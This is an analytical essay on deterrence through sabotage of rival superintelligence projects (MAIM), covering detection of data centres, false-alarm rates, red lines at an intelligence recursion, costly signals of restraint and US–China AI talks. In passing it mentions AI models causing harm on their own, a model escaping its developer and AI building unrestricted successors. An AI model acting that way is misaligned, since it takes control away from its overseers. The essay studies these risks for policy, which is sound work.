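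This only works if the rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research that uses a lot of AI. MIRI doubts that it could, and would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to watch. But a country that obeyed such a rule would give up much more, so the chance of sabotage needed to deter it from breaking the rule rises again.

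The danger of losing control makes deterrence easier. In the earlier game, a 10% chance of losing control eliminated the gain from racing against a rival that holds back. V is then zero, and any threat is enough to deter. Suspicion makes deterrence harder, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating expects to do badly by holding back. It therefore has more to gain from proceeding and less to lose from sabotage.

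### Whether sabotage would stop a project

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates RAND's case that the threat of sabotage isn't credible. A country would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets on its rival's territory, and neither the United States nor China could do that without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the largest data centres are few and exposed.

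Writers on sabotage seem to have different goals in mind. Interrupting one frontier project means disabling the sites where it runs, which is plausible while frontier training needs enormous sites. Preventing a whole country from trying again means disabling all of its chips, including those that companies use for other purposes, because a government under attack could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer.

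Recovery might also be quick. MIRI notes that developers watch a training run closely and can restart from a copy saved before the damage. *Against racing to AGI* adds that there have been rather few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars that involved states with strong cyber forces. Better algorithms and chips also reduce the hardware a given model needs, so developers may eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without large data centres. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI down for a while but not halt it permanently.

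*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) collects arguments on both sides, including a less obvious one in favour of sabotage. A government that feared a rival had tampered with its model might not trust the model with military work, even if the rival had only claimed to have tampered with it. That distrust could reduce the value of a superintelligence without any chips being destroyed.

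MIRI's essay also has a little evidence from two tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides' progress, but the essay's author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt it. MIRI admits the sample is limited. Players in a game also don't face the fear or the domestic politics of a real crisis.

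A delay could still be very valuable. Suppose sabotage stops four attempts in five and sets the developer back six months each time. A government that keeps trying will fail four times on average before it succeeds, losing about two years. That could give safety researchers more time to work and the rival a chance to catch up. RAND and MIRI are right that sabotage probably can't prevent superintelligence permanently, but that criticism is much weaker against a policy meant to delay it.

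### Whether a government would dare

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt that governments would carry out the threat. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that America might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

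Suppose China would lose 100 units of value from an American superintelligence and 500 from a war, and sabotage would lower the chance of that superintelligence by 30 percentage points. Sabotage would then save China 30 units on average, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a war is below 6%. If sabotage lowers the chance of an American superintelligence by only 10 points, because the Americans can rebuild, the limit falls to 2%.

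Governments might really use the lower rungs of the ladder, but these do the target little harm. The upper rungs do much more harm, and for that reason they could also start a war. A threat with a high D will therefore tend to have a low q. MIRI describes this problem as a slide from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes its owner regret trying. Deterrence researchers generally consider denial the more stable of the two, but MIRI doubts that sabotage could deny enough.

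Hendrycks and Khoja expect a rival to back down once it expects a strong response, and Delaney notes that escalating step by step can show that a government is serious. Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the saboteur's fear of war, which is the strongest remaining objection to this kind of deterrence.

Wildeford and Delaney's objection about attribution is weaker. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including that the victim knows who attacked and can almost certainly retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither. It works by disabling a dangerous project before completion, and the threat of anonymous sabotage can deter a developer as effectively as the threat of open sabotage.

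Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but a rival that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will learn nothing from it. If it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a bystander. Covert attacks also weaken the victim's threat to punish attackers, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Poor attribution therefore makes sabotage safer to carry out and so more likely, but much less useful as a warning.

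Secret sabotage could also cause trouble later. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

The norms against such attacks are strong. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. RAND calls the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They add that norms can change, since nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But governments had years to get used to nuclear weapons, and they may have much less time with AI if the recent forecasts are roughly right.

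Rehman and colleagues warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr repeats their concern that a country able to finish its project before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. That would reward the speed and secrecy that MAIM is meant to discourage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, because a government that believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike whatever its official doctrine. But a government that adopts MAIM also has to prepare attacks and keep them ready, and its rival will notice at least some of the preparations. To show that MAIM makes the world safer, its supporters would need to compare it with the alternatives, but their reply to critics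 mostly compares it with an uncontrolled race.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making America's AI sector more resilient, and Mazarr would combine resilience with promises of restraint. Mueller and Mazarr also co-wrote RAND's original critique, so these aren't independent judgements. Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM because every step that protects a data centre from attack also weakens the rival's threat to disable it.

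### Prediction or recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as what states will do by default and as a policy they should strengthen. Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which claim was the main one. A reader who defended the paper in the comments under their article conceded that this "could have been clearer". A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* kept describing hoped-for outcomes as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

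Delaney's review keeps the two claims apart. It breaks the prediction into three parts, taking America as the leader and China as the country that threatens sabotage:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

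Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, while lowering each by ten would give 15%.

China might not fear American superintelligence enough to act, given the doubts among its leading scientists. It might also expect to stay close behind by copying or stealing American models. And the United States might not believe a Chinese threat, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

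The 25% leaves out the possibility that the threat of sabotage is enough, because Delaney counts only attacks that delay American AI. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded, but no attack would take place and China's part of the prediction would be false. The chance that threats or sabotage slow the race is therefore higher than the chance that Delaney's three statements are all true. The chance of a standoff that lasts for decades is presumably lower than either.

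*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime based on threats of sabotage "may be a default". Such a regime could work through repeated attacks, or through governments restraining themselves to avoid provoking one. MIRI, however, asks why nobody has yet seen such threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr would answer that neither side expects a decisive moment. American officials assume the US can stay ahead, and most reports say Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

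MAIM describes some of today's vulnerabilities fairly well, since data centres are exposed and both countries spy. But neither government appears to be holding back because it fears sabotage. For now, MAIM is mainly a recommendation and a forecast of what states would do if they became frightened enough.

Whether to follow the recommendation depends more on how one weighs the possible outcomes than on anything about data centres. Delaney compares a war that MAIM sets off, a negotiated slowdown that it makes possible, and a race that America wins alone. People who think superintelligence will almost certainly go wrong without a long pause may accept some risk of strikes to get one, while people who are more worried about nuclear winter will not. The choice also depends on how much better or worse they think a future shared with China would be than one that America dominates.

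The practical advice also conflicts. A government that prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them somewhat exposed to cyberattack, while one that prefers to race should harden them and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney suggests that both could still fund research on verification and on making AI safe.

### Deterrence among several states

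Other countries could make the same threat. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, whose AI programme is weak. Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

One proposal would turn this into a formal system of deterrence among several sovereign states. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power at a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. The organisation could shut down dangerous work, and so could its members, through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. The members' power is meant to prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical itself. France, Britain and the European Union could begin with an open coalition and announce in fairly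 general terms what would make them act.

The proposal responds to a gap in MAIM. A rule against building superintelligence does not stop two countries with equally good AI from competing over how fast they use it to automate their factories and armies. The organisation's members would be able to see what the AI was doing as well as how powerful it was.

Having more states involved makes it more likely that someone will act. If each of five states has an independent 30% chance of stopping a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does so is 83%, though this is optimistic because each state may wait for another to take the risk. Mistakes also become more likely. If each state has an independent 2% chance per year of intervening because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10% a year.

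A collective off-switch would be far less dangerous than a missile, so false alarms would matter less if the system were fully in place. But the system would require the United States and China to put most of their best chips where other countries could turn them off. MAIM was attractive mainly because it could start without an agreement, whereas this version would need a very ambitious one. Until the two leading powers joined, a European coalition could threaten them only with ordinary sabotage, and it would fear retaliation as much as anyone else.

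## Seeing a rival's progress and deciding when to act

Any state that threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI projects needs to know what those rivals are doing. It can't stop a dangerous project it hasn't detected, and it may start a needless war if it mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are the easiest thing to watch. One with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres larger than this. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

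The example training run that takes five weeks on 100,000 chips would take about eleven months on 10,000. A site that can train a frontier model quickly is therefore big enough to spot, unless its owner hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal but can't rule it out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state might be able to hide the power supply too. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists as a difficulty.

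Frontier AI chips are easier to count than to locate. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has catalogued hold only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies can presumably locate more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a thorough search would still miss about a million chips.

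Even a complete map of the chips would show only a country's computing capacity, not how the country was using it. A data centre can serve customers, train a new model or run automated AI research, and may look much the same from above in each case. Job moves and publications give some idea of what a company's researchers are working on. Learning about unpublished algorithms or unreleased models usually takes a spy, a whistleblower or a cyberattack.

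### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a capability that outsiders could not have inferred from public models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics but do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

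There had been hints. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography. Two days later the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

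The official descriptions disagreed even on how serious the problem was. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA warned separately on the same day of a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the warning concerned the lattice papers or something unpublished, according to a report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁* (2026). The joint statement settled this on 5 December, saying the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. A foreign analyst relying on public evidence could easily have linked the warning to the wrong discovery.

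That analyst could still have guessed from the July results that stronger models would find more weaknesses, but would not have known which cryptography they had broken or when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders still can't work out how long the discoveries stayed secret. Chinese intelligence may have learned more by spying.

Washington has a similar problem with China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. They rated 25 as critical. This is evidence that Chinese models have a related skill, but it does not show whether a Chinese laboratory has made the same discoveries as Anthropic and OpenAI.

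A public release can also understate a company's capabilities. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it said that only trusted testers would at first get the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Arnold's objection to deterrence

MAIM relies on governments noticing a rival's bid for dominance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they could easily miss such a bid or see one that isn't there. MAIM's supporters mostly propose watching chips, compute and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which took considerably less money and hardware than American frontier models and surprised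 senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

R1 is good evidence that governments can misjudge a rival, but weaker evidence that they could miss a leap to superintelligence, because R1 brought a follower closer to the frontier, not far beyond it. Delaney accepts that an unexpected breakthrough could catch China off guard, but thinks it would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

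Arnold's point about spying is harder to answer. A spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods for getting there, so the target cannot know whether the spy came to monitor progress or to steal. The threat of sabotage also depends on information about a rival's progress, yet it gives that rival reason to tighten secrecy and make its programme look weaker than it is.

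Arnold thinks China can track American progress more easily for now than the US can track China's, partly because an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can study the open models that Chinese companies publish, but would find it much harder to get inside the companies.

If intelligence suggests that a rival is near a breakthrough, a government can attack on the evidence it has, or wait for better information and risk letting the rival win. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, which gives both a reason to move first.

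### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that 2% of rival projects are dangerous, and that intelligence analysts flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the analysts would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 16%, would be dangerous.

Better transparency could raise that figure, but it matters a great deal which kind of error it reduces.

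| Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 99% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 67% |

Catching nearly every dangerous project barely changes the share of flagged projects that are dangerous, because harmless projects are so much more common. Most of the improvement comes from clearing harmless projects, and a developer with nothing to hide can help by showing what its chips are doing.

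Analysts could also clear harmless projects by requiring a second warning sign. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 62% of the projects with both signs would be dangerous, but the analysts would miss 19% of dangerous projects instead of 10%. In practice, the signs are unlikely to be independent. For example, a large new data centre for an ordinary cloud service would look suspicious for both its chips and its power use.

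The result also depends on how common dangerous projects are. If 20% of projects are dangerous rather than 2%, then at the original level of accuracy, 69% of flagged projects are dangerous. An alarm should therefore become more believable as the technology approaches superintelligence. But two leaders who disagree about how close it is could interpret the same alarm very differently.

Attacking can still be the better choice when the false-alarm rate is 84%. Let H be the loss from hitting a harmless project and M the loss from leaving a dangerous one alone, and assume that an attack on a dangerous project works and causes no further loss. If p is the chance that a flagged project is dangerous, attacking is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)H. At p = 16%, M must be more than about five and a half times H. A leader who expects a rival's superintelligence to end the country's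 independence could easily believe M is that large, and would then attack knowing that the target was probably harmless.

The same calculation supports starting with a milder response. If a wrong accusation would do almost no harm, a 16% chance is ample reason to ask the rival for an explanation. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country has a very high H, so it needs much better evidence.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

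MIRI sets strict conditions for a red line, meaning a stated threshold whose crossing would bring a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and rivals must be able to explain the line clearly and detect a crossing early enough to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully autonomous. A huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation by themselves would clearly count, but it is much less clear when ordinary research becomes an intelligence recursion. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

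Much of the trouble with the word "fully" is that AI could speed up research greatly before the research crosses a line drawn at full autonomy. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the research work and does it in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Taking over half the work doubles the speed, and taking over 90% makes it ten times as fast. (The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic would correspond to about 41%.) At 90%, the company could do a decade's research in a year, yet people would still do a tenth of the work, so the research would not be fully autonomous. Real speed-ups would be smaller, because the model ignores the time that experiments take.

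MIRI expects developers to exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify a response, which strategists call salami slicing. Drawing the line at a model's abilities rather than its use has its own problems. A model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. Developers themselves struggle to predict a model's abilities, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance. Further training or better tools can also extend those abilities after testing.

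Researchers also disagree about how long a recursion would take. MIRI worries that it could be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Suppose a government needs four weeks to detect a recursion, two to decide what to do, and six to issue two warnings and wait for replies, for a total of twelve weeks. A ten-day recursion would finish before the government detected it. A six-month recursion would leave fourteen weeks for sabotage or a settlement, and a two-year recursion would leave time for several rounds of both.

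Leaders won't know beforehand how fast a recursion will be, so they have to act on what they expect. A government that expects it to take days gains little from waiting for it to start, and so has a reason to attack ordinary research, while one that expects it to take years can wait. Delaney notes that a very slow takeoff might never give America a decisive lead, in which case China would have less reason to intervene. Recursion therefore works best as a red line if it takes roughly months to a couple of years.

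Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may turn out to be too close to superintelligence. They think better transparency would then help states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins.

### Ambiguous and precise thresholds

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia cannot know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk probably makes it more cautious. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" would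 not influence anyone's expectations.

These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but in each of them both sides would know that the event had happened. A country that attacks a power grid knows it has done so, and the victim notices the outage. An AI company, however, might drift into a recursion without agreeing that it had, and a rival might see one in an ordinary research programme. Vagueness about what counts as a violation is therefore more dangerous than vagueness about the response, because it causes more false alarms and leaves an innocent developer unable to tell what to avoid.

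Precise thresholds have a drawback too, because developers can go right up to them. If the limit on a training run were 10²⁷ FLOP, a company could stop at 9 × 10²⁶ and look for improvements that need no more training. Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit less useful every year.

Governments would probably do best to set precise thresholds for things that outsiders can check, such as undeclared data centres above a certain size, and to stay vague about the punishment. The regular talks between governments that Hendrycks and Khoja propose could keep the thresholds up to date. A rule about undeclared data centres would still miss a recursion inside a declared one, and detecting that would take inspectors, checks on the chips or very good spies.

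## Restraint, reassurance and the official US–China channels

Good intelligence can tell a government what its rival is building, but not what the rival would do with it. A country that leads in AI might therefore lower the risk of an attack by convincing others that it would leave them alone even if it could dominate them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, work out how the United States could try. (Patell works at GovAI, a research organisation, and Guest at IAPS.)

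They define restraint narrowly, as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even when AI would make it easy. They call carrying out such a threat "trampling". A restrained country can still build AI as fast as it likes, so restraint mainly reduces a rival's incentive to attack. It does much less to reduce the incentive to race, and it does not address loss of control.

### How much reassurance is enough

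A rival would attack to avoid domination only if it believed that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, and that the United States would use it to dominate others.

Suppose China considers being trampled five times as bad as a preventive war, and is sure that such a war would stop American AI. Attacking is then its better option only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. If it is 90% sure of the first belief, 80% sure of the second and 60% sure of the third, that chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. Reassurance that lowered its confidence in the third belief to 25% would reduce the chance to 18%, just under the threshold. If China were only 50% sure of each of the first two beliefs and still 60% sure of the third, the chance would be 15% without any reassurance.

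Reassurance can therefore be quite imperfect and still prevent a war. Patell and Guest add that it may not have to last for ever, because a rival that expects to catch up only needs to feel safe until then. They accept that their measures would probably not be enough if China were confident in all three beliefs.

American companies, rather than the government, are building the most capable models, but this may not reassure China. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

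### Why promises are hard to believe

A promise about future power is harder to believe than most promises. America might become so powerful that the penalties that matter to it today would no longer matter. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. America's intentions could also change, because of an election or because power changes the people who hold it (the type shift problem).

Strategists call an action a costly signal when its cost makes its message easier to believe. The costs can arise at different times.

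| Kind of signal | When America pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent to show good faith |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Chips that a third party holds as a deposit |

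Suppose a preventive war would leave America 100 worse off. A restrained American government gains nothing from dominating its rivals, while an aggressive one gains 1,000. To avoid the war, the restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 100. The aggressive government would accept up to 1,100, because avoiding the war also lets it gain the 1,000 later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so other countries cannot use it to tell which kind of government they face. Instalment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

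Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty for breaking a pledge is big enough. If an aggressive American government gains 1,000 by breaking a pledge and loses 50 in reputation, it breaks the pledge and is still 950 ahead. If the penalty is above 1,000, both kinds of government keep the pledge, and China can relax without knowing which kind it faces. Ordinary embarrassment is unlikely to be nearly that large a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage over a state that no longer needs them.

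In one version of the model, the pledge also shows which kind of government is making it. If an aggressive government fears losing its advantage so much that it would rather fight at once than leave it unused, it will refuse a pledge with a penalty of 1,100 or more, so a refusal would be a real warning.

### Measures that need no new technology

Governments give up nothing by offering private assurances through diplomats, so on their own these assurances are weak evidence of a government's aims. Regular meetings are more useful, since a promise that officials keep repeating is some evidence that their aims haven't changed. The meetings also help Washington find out whether Beijing believes American promises, which might otherwise become clear too late.

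Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how an AI system should behave. The specification would be more believable if the government could change it only in public, allowed audits whenever anyone removed the rule, and let very few people use models without it. But AI systems don't reliably follow their specifications, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train such a rule away.

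Several of the other proposals concern American institutions:

- Presidents could appoint officials whose careers show a commitment to sovereignty and the limited use of force.
- The Pentagon could stop hiding AI-derived weapons in "waived" special access programmes, about which only a handful of people in Congress receive full information.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and close exceptions that can keep most of its members uninformed about covert action indefinitely.

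The wording of such laws would matter a lot. A 2014 bill on war powers, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

China's leaders would also look at how American presidents have treated Congress in practice. The executive branch argued it did not need congressional approval for air strikes in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Given that record, a new consultation law would probably reassure Beijing only a little. The reforms could even cause alarm, because new rules for AI-derived weapons suggest such weapons are coming.

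Patell and Guest leave open how China could make similar commitments. China would find it harder to tie its hands because it has no independent legislature or press to punish a leader who broke a promise. Its leadership changes less often, which might help with the type shift problem, although a leader can also change their mind.

### Measures that would bind more tightly

The more ambitious proposals would make trampling cause America heavy losses or make it physically impossible. America could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked anyone. The chips would serve as a deposit, which would have to be worth more than everything America could gain from dominance. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, America might be willing to lose a deposit that had looked enormous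 when it was made. America might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main target.

"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of America's arsenal, or America could attack with the rest. Their sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, since America might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons and China might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that switches itself off inside China's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile only has to detect its own location.

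Another option is automatic punishment, for example a switch that cuts power to American military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions return unless the Security Council votes otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but against a much weaker country, and sanctions restored because of a false alarm are easier to reverse than the effects of disabling an army's computers.

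Finally, America could guarantee that its AI systems cannot help with trampling, or will always refuse to. China would have to verify this for every system it knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. An AI system that refuses to design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that other people turn into weapons. It might also help to build a successor without the restriction. Preventing that would mean building AI whose values nobody could later change. This would be the most convincing form of reassurance, but it could make loss of control more likely, because developers may need to change an AI's values if they find that its goals are wrong.

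### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines restraint with other measures in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which is meant to replace MAIM's threats of sabotage. It has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- American intelligence learns as much as possible about AI in China and elsewhere, and gets better at spotting loss of control and tracing attacks to their source.
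- The United States invests enough not to fall decisively behind.
- American society prepares for AI-related harm, with better cyber defences, protected infrastructure, and AI facilities that are dispersed, hardened and partly hidden.

Resilience matters most to Mazarr, who argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side could retaliate after being attacked. Resilience is meant to make a first strike on AI equally pointless.

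A promise not to attack AI programmes differs from the promise not to dominate that Patell and Guest have in mind, and each would reassure a different country. An American government that expects to stay ahead mostly wants to know that China won't sabotage its data centres, while a Chinese government that expects to be behind mostly wants to know that America won't dominate it. It would therefore make sense for China to promise not to sabotage American data centres in exchange for an American promise not to dominate China. If both countries promised only not to sabotage each other, China's main fear would remain.

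Some parts of the strategy also work against each other. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities protects them but makes them harder to count, which causes more false alarms. Keeping level in AI is reassuring only if both sides can do it, but Washington is trying to hold China back by restricting its access to chips.

### Testing the premise of gradual progress

Resilient Equilibrium depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields far ahead of others, so that no single moment allows one country to take control. Even a brilliant discovery would often need years of testing and manufacturing before it changed the balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, argues that a country that alone had superintelligence could be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

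The disagreement is narrower than those images suggest, because Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the final stage to take months to years. The important question is how far one country could pull ahead in that time.

If Anthropic kept up the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated, and its Chinese competitors stayed at the old pace, an eight-month lead would grow to about sixteen months within a year. At the tenfold speed that would come from automating 90% of research, the lead would grow by nine years in a single year. Both figures are too high for a real race, since Chinese developers copy American work and use AI in their own research, but they show how progress could feel gradual in 2026 and much less gradual in 2027 or 2028.

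The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography support Mazarr's view that AI will advance unevenly. But the argument about slow testing and manufacturing is much more convincing for new aircraft than for cyberattacks, because code-breaking doesn't require a factory. A government that secretly learned to read its rival's military messages could gain a large advantage overnight, even if AI were still mediocre at many other things.

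In early 2026, Mazarr also predicted that a series of dangerous incidents could begin within months, including AI models causing harm on their own, and this prediction has held up well.

The evidence so far therefore fits the premise that AI progress is gradual, but relying on that premise in the years ahead is risky. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality and that crossing one clear threshold could change everything. The promises and the preparations for harm would be useful whether or not progress stays gradual, but relying on them alone makes sense only if it does.

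### Official talks from Geneva to Beijing

Neither government has adopted anything as demanding as these proposals. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This set a useful precedent, but both sides conceded little, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

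Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. There they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase: Washington promoted deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The phrase describes relations in general, so it is little evidence of whether either side feels less need to race or to strike first.

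### The September texts

Trade officials ran the talks, which took place on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Quartz (2026) had reported in July that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American delegation. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

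After the visit, each government published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
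| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical in substance, which is a good sign, although the Chinese text omits the term that the White House says Xi agreed to use. Neither text defines an incident. Washington uses "SI" so broadly that an incident could be anything from a chatbot's mistake to a model that escapes its developer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

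The Chinese statement adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

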